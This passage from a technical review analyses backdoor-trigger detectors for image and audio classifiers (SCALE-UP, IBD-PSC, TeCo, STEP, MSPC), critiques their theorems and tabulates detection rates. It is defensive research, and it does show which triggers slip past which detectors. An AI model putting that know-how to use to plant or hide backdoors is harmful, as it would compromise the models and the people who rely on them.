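- Semantic-preserving disturbances leave the speech recognisable. STEP applies eleven of them, including noise, room echo, filtering and a change of speed, and notes whether each one changes the label. A fragile trigger should give unusually many changes.

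The fifteen mixtures and eleven distortions take 26 queries beyond the first. STEP then trains a separate anomaly detector for each family on clean recordings alone. It rescales the two anomaly scores, $s_B$ for breaking and $s_P$ for preserving, and combines them:

$$s=(1-\beta)\,s_P+\beta\,s_B,\qquad \beta=\frac{1/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_P^2+1/\sigma_B^2}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_P^2$ are the variances of the two scores on clean recordings, so the score with the lower variance gets more weight. If the variances are 0.01 for breaking and 0.04 for preserving, $\beta$ is 0.8.

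The main test used a speaker-recognition model and seven attacks. STEP's average AUROC was 0.979, against 0.904 for STRIP, which also mixes inputs but needs the model's probabilities. At the threshold where STEP missed triggered recordings and flagged clean ones equally often, both error rates averaged 4.5%. The table shows what each half of the detector contributed on three attacks.

| Attack | Trigger | Breaking only | Preserving only | Both |
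|---|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | A steady added tone | 0.998 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| EmoBack | An emotional tone of voice | 0.566 | 0.944 | 0.977 |
| TrojanRoom | The echo of a particular room | 0.581 | 0.940 | 0.957 |

A tone added to the recording survives mixing with another voice, much as a patch survives noise. An emotional tone of voice or a room echo runs through the whole recording, so mixing disrupts it along with the speech. The first column supports the object-or-trigger account.

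The second column is weaker evidence of fragility than it appears. STEP's anomaly detectors are trained only on clean recordings, so a high score does not show whether a triggered recording's label changed more or less often than usual. The experiments used a linear one-class detector, which, if applied directly to a list of label changes, flags recordings with unusually few changes, a sign of stability. Comparing how often the labels of clean and triggered recordings changed would show whether the triggers really were fragile.

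TeCo's results on the same model raise the same doubt. Its AUROC averaged 0.228 and fell to 0.048 on TrojanRoom, where it almost always ranked a clean recording as more suspicious than a triggered one. *STEP* attributes this to corruptions harming clean speech more than the triggers, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the TrojanRoom trigger is fragile. A low TeCo score could also come from a trigger that fails immediately under every corruption, like the one in image C. The implementation may also be wrong, because *STEP* describes TeCo as looking for "suspiciously high prediction consistency", the reverse of Liu and colleagues' rule. If the researchers scored it that way, the correct average would be 0.772.

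### Why SCALE-UP failed on audio

SCALE-UP's AUROC of about 0.5 on all seven audio attacks is weak evidence about triggers, because the speaker-recognition model rescales each recording, which cancels the amplification. For example, doubling a recording with samples of 0.1 and −0.2 gives 0.2 and −0.4. If the model divides each recording by its largest absolute value, both versions become 0.5 and −1.

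A second test in *STEP* supports this explanation. On a speaker-verification system that did not rescale each recording, SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.98. The attack used a fixed tone, much like SineTone, the attack on which SCALE-UP scored 0.501 in the main test. The two systems also differed in their networks and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rescaling, as switching it on and off in a single model would. Even so, SCALE-UP's failure in the main test supports neither side of the dispute, because the disturbance never reached the object or the trigger.

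### An experiment that would settle the question for images

Most of the image results compare averages over clean images with averages over triggered ones. A decisive experiment would compare each image with its own triggered version. Researchers would plant a patch, a blended picture, a warp and an ISSBA trigger in separate but otherwise identical networks, and train one clean network as a control. They would apply amplification and TeCo's fifteen corruptions, at increasing strength, to each test image with and without the trigger. For each disturbance, they would record the strength at which each version's predicted label changed, and the new label.

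If triggered images are generally more stable, their predictions should survive longer than those of their clean versions under nearly every disturbance. If the object-or-trigger account is right, which version lasts longer should depend on the disturbance, in the same way for most images with the same trigger. That account also predicts that a triggered image will return to its true class when the trigger stops working before the object becomes unrecognizable. If clean images switch to the target label once the model can no longer recognize them, some of the apparent stability of triggered images comes from the model defaulting to that label.

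Researchers could use the same records to compute both detectors' scores for every image. They could then count how many triggered images behave like A, which TeCo misses, and how many behave like D, which SCALE-UP misses.

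## Whether the proposed theories explain the behaviour

Comparing when the object and the trigger fail describes how predictions change, but doesn't explain why training produces a trigger that survives amplification or responds unevenly to corruption. The SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC papers each offer a theorem, and the TeCo paper offers a hypothesis about training. Published results, some from the same papers, test all three.

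### SCALE-UP's theorem: labels by resemblance

Guo and colleagues replace the network with a kernel regression, a model that compares a new image with every training image. Each training image votes for its own label, and its vote counts for more if it closely resembles the new image. A function called a kernel measures the resemblance:

$$K(x,x_i)=e^{-2\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$$

The double bars stand for the distance between two images, treated as lists of pixel values, and $\gamma$ sets how fast resemblance fades with distance. Identical images have a resemblance of 1. The model's score for the target label is that label's share of the vote:

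$$\phi_t(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N_b}K(x,x_i)\,y_i+\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}K(x,x'_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N_b}K(x,x_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}K(x,x'_j)}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the clean training image $x_i$ belongs to the target class and 0 otherwise. The $N_p$ poisoned images $x'_j$ all count towards the target label.

The formula comes from *AEVA* (2021), which presents a way to detect backdoored models. *AEVA* used it for a different claim, that when an optimiser looks for a change that pushes images towards the target label, the change it finds becomes confined, on average, to the trigger's pixels as the number of poisoned images goes to infinity.

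Guo and colleagues' theorem is that, as $N_p$ approaches $N_b$, a triggered image keeps the target label when all its pixels are multiplied by any $n\geq 1$.

1. Leave the clean images of the target class out of the numerator. This can only lower the score, so the target label still wins if it wins without them.
2. Set $N_p=N_b$. The target label then gets at least half the vote if the poisoned training images together resemble the amplified image $n x'$ at least as much as the clean ones do.
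3. Pair each clean training image with its own triggered copy. The two differ only in the trigger's pixels, so only those pixels decide which is closer to $n x'$.
4. Compare the squared distances at one such pixel, where the trigger has the value $t$ and the clean image has the value $x_i$. With $\delta=t-x_i$, the difference is
$$(nt-x_i)^2-(nt-t)^2=\delta^2+2(n-1)\,\delta t$$
5. Assume that the cross term $\delta t$ averages to zero. Only $\delta^2$ remains, which is positive, so the triggered copy is closer and the target label wins.

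### Where the kernel argument fails

The last step of the proof does not hold for every trigger. The following counterexample is not from the paper. Suppose a trigger pixel of 0.2 covers an image pixel of 0.5, and the defender multiplies by 3. The trigger pixel becomes 0.6, which is 0.1 away from the clean pixel but 0.4 away from the original trigger pixel. The difference in step 4 is $0.1^2-0.4^2=-0.15$, so the inequality reverses and the amplified image looks more like the clean training image. The table repeats the calculation for other pixels with the same multiplier.

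| Trigger pixel | Image pixel | Amplified trigger pixel | Difference | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 − 0.16 = −0.15 | clean image |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 | triggered copy |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 | triggered copy |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.61 − 2.56 = 1.05 | triggered copy |

The difference is negative whenever the image pixel lies between $t$ and $(2n-1)t$. The argument therefore works for black trigger pixels and for pixels brighter than what they cover, but fails for dark grey pixels on a lighter background. A square of random pixel values, like the one Guo and colleagues used for BadNets, contains all three kinds of pixel. If its values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the image pixels average 0.5, the cross term averages 1/12 instead of the assumed zero, an error in the direction that supports the theorem.

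A bigger problem is that the proof requires nearly half the training set to be poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images, the poisoned images would outweigh the clean ones only if each had, on average, more than nine times the weight of a clean image. A kernel that fades quickly with distance could give them that much weight, but the proof does not show that it does. Guo and colleagues write that the result also holds when the network overfits the poisoned images, but the proof does not involve overfitting.

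In the kernel formula, adding poisoned images increases the target label's share of the vote. If that share explained SCALE-UP's success, detection should improve as the poisoning rate rises. Hou and colleagues ran SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 2% to 10%. AUROC stayed between 0.959 and 0.971 for BadNets, with no clear trend, and fell from 0.746 to 0.672 for WaNet.

The theorem also covers only triggers that stamp or blend one fixed pattern onto the image, which excludes WaNet and ISSBA. ISSBA was one of the two attacks in which Guo and colleagues first observed the stability under amplification that the theorem is meant to explain.

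Even for a fixed pattern, the conclusion depends on the kind of kernel model. Guo and colleagues' formula divides by the total resemblance, so the nearest training images determine the prediction however distant they are. Radial basis function networks use the same kind of kernel but add up the resemblances without dividing by their total. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from the training data. With this kind of network, a triggered image would also lose its high-confidence prediction if the defender amplified it far enough.

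### Why clean images lose their label

A detector also needs the predicted labels of clean images to change. SCALE-UP's theorem does not cover clean images, although the kernel formula could. Suppose an image of a ship is a single pixel of 0.3, and the nearest bright training image is a frog of 0.8. Multiplying the ship by 3 gives 0.9, so the model labels it a frog. But Guo and colleagues did not work out the case of clean images, and a real network can change its label for other reasons.

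Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, identify one reason a prediction can survive scaling. Tripling the input to a convolution, a pooling layer or the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, triples the output. A fully connected layer does the same unless it adds a constant, called a bias. In a network without biases, all the class scores triple, so the highest stays highest. Batch normalisation breaks this pattern because it subtracts a stored mean and adds a shift.

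Geng and colleagues trained networks with and without biases and then darkened the test images. The networks without biases also had no ordinary batch normalisation. The table gives accuracy at three multipliers.

| Images and network | Biases | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 0.25 | Multiplier 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | yes | 67.6% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | no | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
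| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | yes | 75.4% | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | no | 73.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |

They tested only darkening, but the algebra holds for any positive multiplier. Clean images can therefore lose their label under amplification only because of the network's constants or because the defender clips the pixels, and the theorem leaves out both. Without constants or clipping, every image would keep its label at every multiplier, so all SPC values would equal 1, with or without a trigger, and SCALE-UP's AUROC would be 0.5.

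*AEVA* gives another reason, which applies to faint triggers. If adding a faint pattern moves any image to the target label, every image must already lie close to the boundary of the target class. The researchers backdoored ResNet-44 models for CIFAR-10 with random watermarks at 10% opacity as triggers, then added very slight random noise to clean images. When the watermark covered the whole image, 67.8% of the clean images switched to the target label. The figure fell to 6.4% with a 16-by-16 watermark and 0.24% with a 2-by-2 watermark, barely above the 0.2% of images that a clean model got wrong.

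A backdoored model's predictions on clean images may change easily when its trigger is faint and covers the whole picture. Small patch triggers don't seem to have this effect, yet SCALE-UP detects them best, so the effect cannot be the general explanation.

### IBD-PSC's theorem: the widest class wins

Hou and colleagues' theorem covers clean and triggered images alike. It treats the features of each class at a given layer as a Gaussian cloud, which is densest at its mean and thins out at a rate set by its standard deviation. The model assigns an image to the class whose cloud most plausibly produced its features. The argument runs as follows:

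1. In a well-trained clean model, all the clouds have about the same spread.
2. A trigger changes the image very little, so it shifts the features by an amount that a linear approximation can describe.
3. After the shift, an image of any class must fit the target cloud better than any other cloud.
4. Comparing the fit to two Gaussian clouds gives a quadratic expression in the features, whose leading coefficient has the sign of $\sigma_t^2-\sigma_c^2$. Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the target class and $\sigma_c$ that of another class. The expression can be positive everywhere only if $\sigma_t>\sigma_c$, so the target class has the widest spread.
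5. Far from all the means, the widest cloud is the most plausible source. Enough amplification therefore sends every image to the target class.

An example with a single feature shows how the last step works. Suppose an ordinary class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target class has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A clean image has the feature value −2, where the density is 0.054 for the ordinary class and 0.0088 for the target class. The ordinary class is about 6 times as likely, so the model picks it. The defender then multiplies the feature by 3, which moves it to −6. This value is still further from the target mean than from the ordinary mean, but it is only 4.5 standard deviations from the target mean and 6 from the ordinary mean. The target class is now about 1,300 times as likely, so the label has changed, which happens once the feature falls below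 about −3.4.

A triggered image keeps its label because it is already in the target class, while other images change labels as they move into that class. This would explain the difference between clean and triggered images.

However, the proof does not establish that the target class must be wider. Step 4 requires the expression to be positive everywhere, but real images occupy a limited range. For example, if two clouds have means of 0 and 10 and both have a standard deviation of 1, a trigger that adds 10 to the feature moves nearly every image from the first cloud into the second. The backdoor therefore works even though the spreads are equal.

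Step 2 is also doubtful, because Hou and colleagues assume that the trigger's length is far below 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Their 3-by-3 grid covers 27 colour values, three per pixel. If each changes by 0.5, the length is $0.5\sqrt{27}$, or about 2.6.

### Tests of the widest-class theorem

According to the theorem, amplifying any single batch normalisation layer by a large enough factor should send every clean image to the target label. Hou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with factors from 5 to 100,000. Each table cell gives the share of clean images that received the target label at a factor of 10, then at 100,000.

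| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 16% / 29% |
| WaNet | 54% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| BATT | 39% / 100% | 2% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Adap-Patch | 0% / 0.4% | 27% / 94% | 90% / 96% |

In eight of the twelve cases, every clean image ended up with the target label, and in two more, at least 94% did. This is good evidence of a pull towards the target class, though the experiment had no clean model for comparison and the target was always class 0.

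The other two cases contradict the theorem. For Adap-Patch at layer 1, fewer than 1% of clean images moved to the target. For BadNets at layer 15, the share levelled off at 29%. Larger factors would probably not change this, since raising the factor from 1,000 to 100,000 added only 0.01 and 0.12 percentage points respectively. Hou and colleagues use these results to justify amplifying several layers, but do not reconcile them with the theorem.

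A theorem by Hein and colleagues fits these exceptions better. It covers networks made of ReLUs and linear steps with added constants. If an input to such a network grows along a fixed direction, the prediction almost always settles on one class, which depends on the direction, and the confidence approaches 100%. Batch normalisation is a linear step with constants when it uses stored averages, so the theorem should apply to the layers above an amplified one, though not directly to pixels, which have a maximum value. Clean images whose features point in different directions can therefore settle on different classes, as they seem to have done for BadNets at layer 15. The theorem does not explain why they so often settle on the target class.

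According to the widest-class theorem, clean images from the target class should remain in that class when the model is amplified. Hou and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen clean images of the target class, "airplane", and averaged the outputs of the amplified models. Confidence moved away from "airplane" and concentrated in another class, which tended to be one the model classifies less accurately, such as "cat", where its accuracy was below 90% against an average of about 94%. The researchers call this unexpected and leave the cause to future work.

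The drift away from the target class helps the detector, because IBD-PSC would flag all clean airplanes if they stayed airplanes with high confidence. It wrongly flagged only 0.2% of clean target-class images for BadNets but 69% for WaNet, which is closer to what the theorem implies. The pull towards the target thus varies with the attack as well as the layer. Li and colleagues found similar variation in tests of PSBD, where dropout moved clean images to the target label on CIFAR-10 but to other classes on Tiny ImageNet.

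The theorem also does not explain what happens in a clean model, where, by step 1, all the classes have the same spread. If two such classes have means of −2 and 2, an image with the feature value 1 belongs to the class with mean 2, and it still does after amplification to 3 or 30. Yet Hou and colleagues found that confidence fell in their clean model as they amplified more layers. A clean model has no target class, so a wide target class cannot be the cause. A more likely cause is that the amplified features no longer match the stored means and other constants in the network.

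Hou and colleagues predicted that shrinking the parameters would make detection worse, and they count the poor results as support for the theorem. But smaller final features generally reduce the differences between the class scores, which lowers confidence for every image. That alone could put triggered images below the detector's threshold of 0.9, regardless of the spread of the target class.

### TeCo's hypothesis: a shortcut from two goals

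Liu and colleagues suggest that uneven robustness comes from the two-part loss used to train a backdoored model. In their account, the part for triggered images teaches the model a shortcut, an easy cue that it uses instead of the more difficult evidence in the picture. The shortcut works on the training images, but some corruptions may disrupt it and others may not.

To test this, they measured how differently a model responds to corruption of an image and of its triggered version. For corruption $k$ at a given severity, let $a_k$ be the change in the model's output for the clean image and $b_k$ the change for the triggered one. The measure adds up

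$$(a_k-b_k)^2$$

over all images, corruptions and severities. Liu and colleagues tracked it while training PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, ISSBA and the low-frequency attack, without letting it influence the training. As the two-part loss fell, the measure rose.

The opposing curves show that the model comes to treat triggered and clean images differently under corruption, but not that its response to triggered images becomes less even across corruptions. The measure can have the same value whether that response is uneven or just stable. Suppose every corruption changes the output for a clean image by 0.2. If the output for the triggered image never changes, each term is $(0.2-0)^2=0.04$. If it changes by 0.4 under half the corruptions and not at all under the rest, each term is again 0.04. The first response is perfectly even and would get a TeCo score of 0, while the second has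 the unevenness that TeCo is designed to detect. Recording the TeCo score during training would have tested this more directly.

The timing of the changes is also weak evidence of a cause. An untrained network gives similar outputs for all images, so the measure starts low and can rise once the model begins to label an image and its triggered version differently. Liu and colleagues' attempts to remove the difference through training are more informative, because they usually weakened the attack or the classifier.

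SRA tests whether the two-part loss is necessary, because the attacker edits a finished model and never trains the complete model with two goals. Hou and colleagues still measured an AUROC of 0.933 for TeCo on SRA. This result weakens the claim about the loss more than the shortcut explanation, since a narrow path that responds to the trigger could still count as a shortcut. The many false alarms on Liu and colleagues' clean traffic-sign classifier showed that uneven robustness also occurs without a backdoor.

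### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations are hard to play off against each other because they mostly answer different questions.

| Question | SCALE-UP's theorem | IBD-PSC's theorem | TeCo's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which label does an amplified triggered image get? | The target label | The target label | No prediction |
| Which label does an amplified clean image get? | No prediction | The target label, whatever its class | No prediction |
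| Does more poisoning make triggered images more stable? | Yes | No prediction | No prediction |
| Do corruptions affect a trigger unevenly? | No prediction | No prediction | Yes, but not which ones break it |
| Which result fits worst? | Good detection at low poisoning rates | Clean images that settle outside the target class | Good detection of SRA |

Of the three theories, IBD-PSC's theorem makes the strongest predictions and the largest number of correct ones, though it does not hold in every case. SCALE-UP's theorem describes conditions that almost none of the experiments resemble. TeCo's hypothesis is plausible but too vague to predict that noise would matter more than blur, or that a patch trigger and a warping trigger would respond differently.

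### Later theory

*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) also uses kernel regression, but with a kernel derived from the network itself. It reports that an attack gets stronger when the poisoned training images carry a fainter trigger, especially if the training data also contains a similar clean image. If the attacker then uses the trigger at full strength on test images, it is stronger than the one the model learned, much as it is after amplification. This supports the idea behind SCALE-UP better than Guo and colleagues' own theorem does. In some cases the attack also needed only about a tenth as many poisoned images as the usual method, so a kernel analysis does not have to assume that half the data is poisoned.

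*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses linear classifiers on data drawn from Gaussian distributions and finds that attack success rises with trigger strength up to a point, then declines. Experiments with ResNet-18 showed the same pattern. This result concerns trigger strength during training, whereas SCALE-UP changes only the test image. In a linear classifier that has already learned the trigger, strengthening the trigger raises the target label's score.

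*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) compares a purely linear model with one that learns a feature for the trigger. In the second model, the part that detects the trigger has a coefficient $\beta$ whose size is proportional to $\pi A^2$, where $\pi$ is the poisoning rate and $A$ is how far the trigger moves an image along that feature. On a triggered image, this part contributes $\tfrac{\beta}{2}A^2$ to the margin by which one label beats the other.

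The formula suggests why triggers might survive amplification, though this is an inference. If a defender triples the trigger's displacement in a trained model, $\beta$ stays the same and the trigger's contribution becomes nine times as large. The contribution of features to which the model responds linearly only triples, so the trigger increasingly dominates. Guo and colleagues' intuition was instead that a network responds more linearly to triggers than to ordinary features. Researchers could compare the two ideas by amplifying only the trigger, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and plotting the target label's score before softmax against the multiplier. A straight line would favour Guo and colleagues' idea, and an upward curve would favour the newer theory.

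## Whether the score measures the trigger or the image

SCALE-UP's theorem does not account for clipping, although clipping largely determines what an amplified image looks like. Multiplying the pixel values can turn a bright image almost blank, while a dark one may become easier to recognise. Brightness alone can therefore give a clean image a high SPC value or a triggered image a low one.

### What clipping does to a patch and to a dark object

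On a scale of 0 to 255, a pixel turns white once its value times the multiplier reaches 255. At multiplier 11, every pixel above 23 turns white. The table gives the lowest value that turns white at each of SCALE-UP's multipliers and shows the effect on a mid-grey background and a dark one.

| Multiplier | Lowest value that turns white | A background of 128 becomes | A background of 20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
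| 3 | 85 | 255 | 60 |
| 5 | 51 | 255 | 100 |
| 7 | 37 | 255 | 140 |
| 9 | 29 | 255 | 180 |
| 11 | 24 | 255 | 220 |

A white patch stays at 255 in every copy. On the mid-grey background it disappears in all five copies, because the background turns white too. If the model then changes its prediction each time, the SPC value is 0 and the triggered image passes as clean. On the dark background the patch is still visible at multiplier 11, but its difference from the background shrinks from 235 to 35.

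The colour of the patch also matters, because red, green and blue are clipped separately. A pure red patch on the mid-grey background becomes a red patch on white, which is easy to see. In a black-and-white grid, the white squares blend into the background and only the black ones stay visible.

Dark objects cause the opposite error. Suppose a black cat whose fur has pixel values between 5 and 20 sits on a floor with a value of 150. At multiplier 11, the floor is white and the fur ranges from 55 to 220. The outline is intact, and the lightest and darkest parts of the fur now differ by 165 instead of 15. The model will probably still recognise a cat, so SCALE-UP will flag a clean picture. The extreme case is the purely black-and-white picture that Hou and colleagues describe, which multiplication does not change at all. Multiplication similarly had no effect on the audio model that rescaled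 every recording.

### Failures in poisoned training sets

Pal and colleagues looked for such errors in real images. They trained ResNet-18 models on poisoned data and computed the SPC values of the training images with multipliers from 2 to 12. For BadNets, poisoned images scored higher than clean ones on average, but the values varied widely within both groups. For Blend, the two groups were indistinguishable, and AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.503. At a threshold of 0.5, the score flagged 13% of the Blend images and 18% of the clean ones.

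The researchers then examined individual images with misleading scores. Poisoned images with low scores had lost their trigger. Clipping had erased it in some, such as a CIFAR-10 picture whose blended pattern had almost vanished at multiplier 7, and in others it had merged with the background. Most clean images with high scores showed dark objects that kept their structure.

They also found two less common causes of high scores in clean images. In one, a picture, such as one of an airplane, turned completely white, and the model gave the white image the same label as the original. The model gives a completely white image only one label, so this error affects only pictures with that label.

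The other cause was an accidental cue. Amplifying one picture of a cat left only a yellow patch, but the model still predicted "cat". Pal and colleagues cut out the patch and pasted it onto a black image, a faintly noisy image and another CIFAR-10 picture. The model predicted "cat" for the first two but not the third. The patch could determine the label only when the picture contained no other object, whereas a real trigger overrides the object. SCALE-UP can fail to distinguish the two because strong amplification often removes the object.

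### Amplifying only the trigger

To correct these errors, Pal and colleagues amplify only the part of the image that contains the trigger. Their method, mask-aware scaled prediction consistency (MSPC), searches a training set for poisoned images. It needs no clean images, but the defender must train a model on the suspicious data.

The score uses a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and a small shift $\tau$, which is 0.1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The defender changes each image $x$ to

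$$x^m=(x-\tau)\odot m$$

and then multiplies it by each factor $n$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$, which runs from 2 to 12. The score is

$$\mathrm{MSPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{S}}\phi_n(x)$$

where $\phi_n(x)$ is 1 if the model gives $n\cdot x^m$ the same label as the original image, and −1 if it does not. If 8 of the 11 copies keep the label, the score is $(8-3)/11$, or about 0.45.

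A mask $m$ that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere turns the grey background black, so the white patch stays visible at every multiplier. The mask also hides the black cat, so a clean picture can no longer keep its label because of a dark object.

The shift preserves detail in darker parts of the trigger. Without it, pixels with values 0.12 and 0.15 both reach the maximum of 1 when multiplied by 11. The shift lowers them to 0.02 and 0.05, so multiplying by 11 gives 0.22 and 0.55, and they remain distinct.

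The defender does not know where the trigger is, so the method has to learn the mask. That would be easier if the defender knew which images were poisoned, but finding them is the purpose of the mask. MSPC treats this as a two-level optimisation, in which one level divides the images into clean and poisoned and the other finds the best mask for that division. The procedure alternates between them:

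1. Train a model on the suspicious data.
2. Set the mask to 1 at every pixel and compute the score of every training image. Mark an image as poisoned ($w_i=1$) if its score is positive and as clean ($w_i=0$) if it is negative.
3. Keep these marks fixed and adjust the mask so that the model's output for the marked images changes as little as possible under amplification.
4. Compute the scores again with the new mask, update the marks and repeat. Pal and colleagues used four rounds.

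Step 3 cannot use the labels directly, because a label either changes or stays the same and so gives no indication of which way to adjust the mask. It uses the model's probabilities instead:

$$\min_{m}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{n\in\mathcal{S}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x_i)\,\|\,F(n\cdot x_i^m)\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images and $F$ gives the model's class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the probabilities for the amplified image differ from those for the original. All images share one mask. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large masks, so the mask should shrink to the part of the trigger that matters.

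Pal and colleagues present the fixed threshold of 0 as a practical advantage, since the defender doesn't have to choose one. A score above 0 means that more than half of the copies kept their label, which is the same as an SPC value above 0.5. The improvement over plain SPC must therefore come from the mask and the shift.

It is less clear why the alternation works when the first selection of images is poor. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 5,000 Blend images, the plain score at a threshold of 0.5 flags about 640 of them and about 8,200 clean images. The first round of MSPC differs from the plain score only by the shift, so the first mask may come mostly from clean images. Pal and colleagues call the alternating procedure a compromise and justify it by its results.

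### How well MSPC works

The table compares plain SPC with MSPC on the same training sets. The poisoning rate was 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it was 0.3%. The last two columns give the share of poisoned images caught, then the share of clean images flagged.

| Images and attack | SPC, AUROC | MSPC, AUROC | SPC, caught / flagged | MSPC, caught / flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.832 | 0.951 | 57% / 19% | 100% / 16% |
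| CIFAR-10, Blend | 0.503 | 0.953 | 13% / 18% | 100% / 10% |
| CIFAR-10, Label-Consistent | 0.925 | 0.954 | 94% / 18% | 100% / 14% |
| CIFAR-10, TUAP | 0.813 | 0.928 | 59% / 19% | 99% / 15% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 0.769 | 0.955 | 56% / 18% | 100% / 10% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 0.726 | 0.933 | 44% / 19% | 88% / 11% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 0.331 | 0.905 | 4% / 18% | 90% / 12% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 0.979 | 0.998 | 96% / 7% | 100% / 0.6% |
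| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 0.712 | 0.993 | 32% / 7% | 98% / 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WaNet | 0.991 | 0.998 | 98% / 4% | 100% / 0.5% |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 0.966 | 0.998 | 99% / 16% | 100% / 0.6% |
| ImageNet subset, Blend | 0.632 | 0.984 | 35% / 15% | 94% / 0.3% |

The large gains on Blend support the explanation that clipping had hidden the trigger. On CIFAR-10, plain SPC did best on Label-Consistent, whose patch contains only the values 0 and 255. Multiplication does not change such a patch, and its black pixels stand out against a white background. This result is also consistent with the clipping explanation, but pixel values are not the only difference between Label-Consistent and the other attacks.

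MSPC did poorly on the style-changing attack DFST, with an AUROC of 0.575 on CIFAR-10 and large differences between runs. STRIP scored higher than MSPC on six of the eight CIFAR-10 attacks, including DFST, but it needs clean images, and its AUROC on Adaptive-Blend was only 0.138.

On CIFAR-10, removing the BadNets images and the 16% of clean images flagged by mistake cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.5% after retraining, but clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 81.4%. On the ImageNet subset, MSPC flagged hardly any clean images but missed about 6% of the Blend images, enough for the retrained model to learn the backdoor again, with an attack success rate of 89%. Pal and colleagues let the user decide what to do with the flagged images and do not recommend retraining in particular.

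Hou and colleagues got much worse results when they ran the public MSPC code on WaNet. AUROC was 0.747, and the method caught 55% of the poisoned images and flagged 19% of the clean ones. They suspect the results differ because they used the full attack, with its extra random warps, whereas Pal and colleagues only poisoned the data. They also ran IBD-PSC on the same task, and it caught every poisoned image and flagged 8% of the clean ones.

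MSPC is not a replacement for SCALE-UP as a filter on live inputs, because it learns its mask from a whole training set that includes poisoned images, and someone who rents or buys a finished model normally has no such set. A defender who had already learned a mask could apply it to incoming images, but Pal and colleagues did not test this.

Tests by Pal and colleagues also help explain SCALE-UP's poor results on vision transformers. When they fine-tuned a small transformer on data with ordinary BadNets patches, plain SPC had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.917 on the three image collections. Huang and colleagues had used optimised patches and measured AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.81, with false positive rates of 31% for BadViT and 42% for TrojViT. The optimised patches therefore probably account for much of the drop, although Pal and colleagues scored training images rather than new ones.

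### False alarms in the target class

A clean image's class also affects whether a detector flags it. Hou and colleagues measured false positive rates on CIFAR-10 separately for clean images of the target class and all other clean images.

| Attack | SCALE-UP, target class | SCALE-UP, other classes | IBD-PSC, target class | IBD-PSC, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.7% | 29.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
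| Blend | 54.3% | 19.8% | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| PhysicalBA | 90.6% | 24.0% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| WaNet | 76.7% | 28.1% | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 93.9% | 20.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| BATT | 57.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| SRA | 65.6% | 29.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Adap-Patch | 93.8% | 25.8% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

SCALE-UP flags clean images of the target class two to five times as often as other clean images. AUROC can stay high despite this, because the target class makes up only a tenth of the clean images. In the same paper, SCALE-UP has an AUROC of 0.942 on ISSBA, even though it flags almost every clean picture of an airplane. Hou and colleagues say they used the version of SCALE-UP with the per-class correction, but the correction evidently did not remove the difference between classes.

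IBD-PSC has far fewer false alarms in most cases, with clean airplanes under WaNet as the main exception. Counting labels instead of averaging confidence would raise the false alarm rate on those airplanes to 81%. Hou and colleagues conclude from plots of four attacks that IBD-PSC separates clean from triggered images whether or not the clean image belongs to the target class. Their measurements support this for BadNets and BATT but contradict it for WaNet. Across all ten classes, IBD-PSC falsely flags about 14% of clean images under WaNet and less than 2% under BadNets.

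The backdoor may cause SCALE-UP's extra false alarms by making the model predict the target label whenever it cannot recognise an image. Clean images of the target class would then keep their label even after amplification made them unrecognisable. But the target was "airplane" in all of these tests, and pictures of airplanes often contain a lot of bright sky, so a model without a backdoor might also label a blank white image "airplane". Measuring the rates again with other target labels, and on a clean model, would distinguish between the two explanations.

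A study of unbalanced training sets also points to a default label. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) planted BadNets backdoors in MNIST's handwritten digits after shrinking nine of the ten classes and leaving the attacker's target class large. The table gives SCALE-UP's results next to the large class's share of the training set, as implied by the class sizes.

| Large class is bigger by a factor of | Its share of the training set | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged |
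|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 98.9% | 17.5% |
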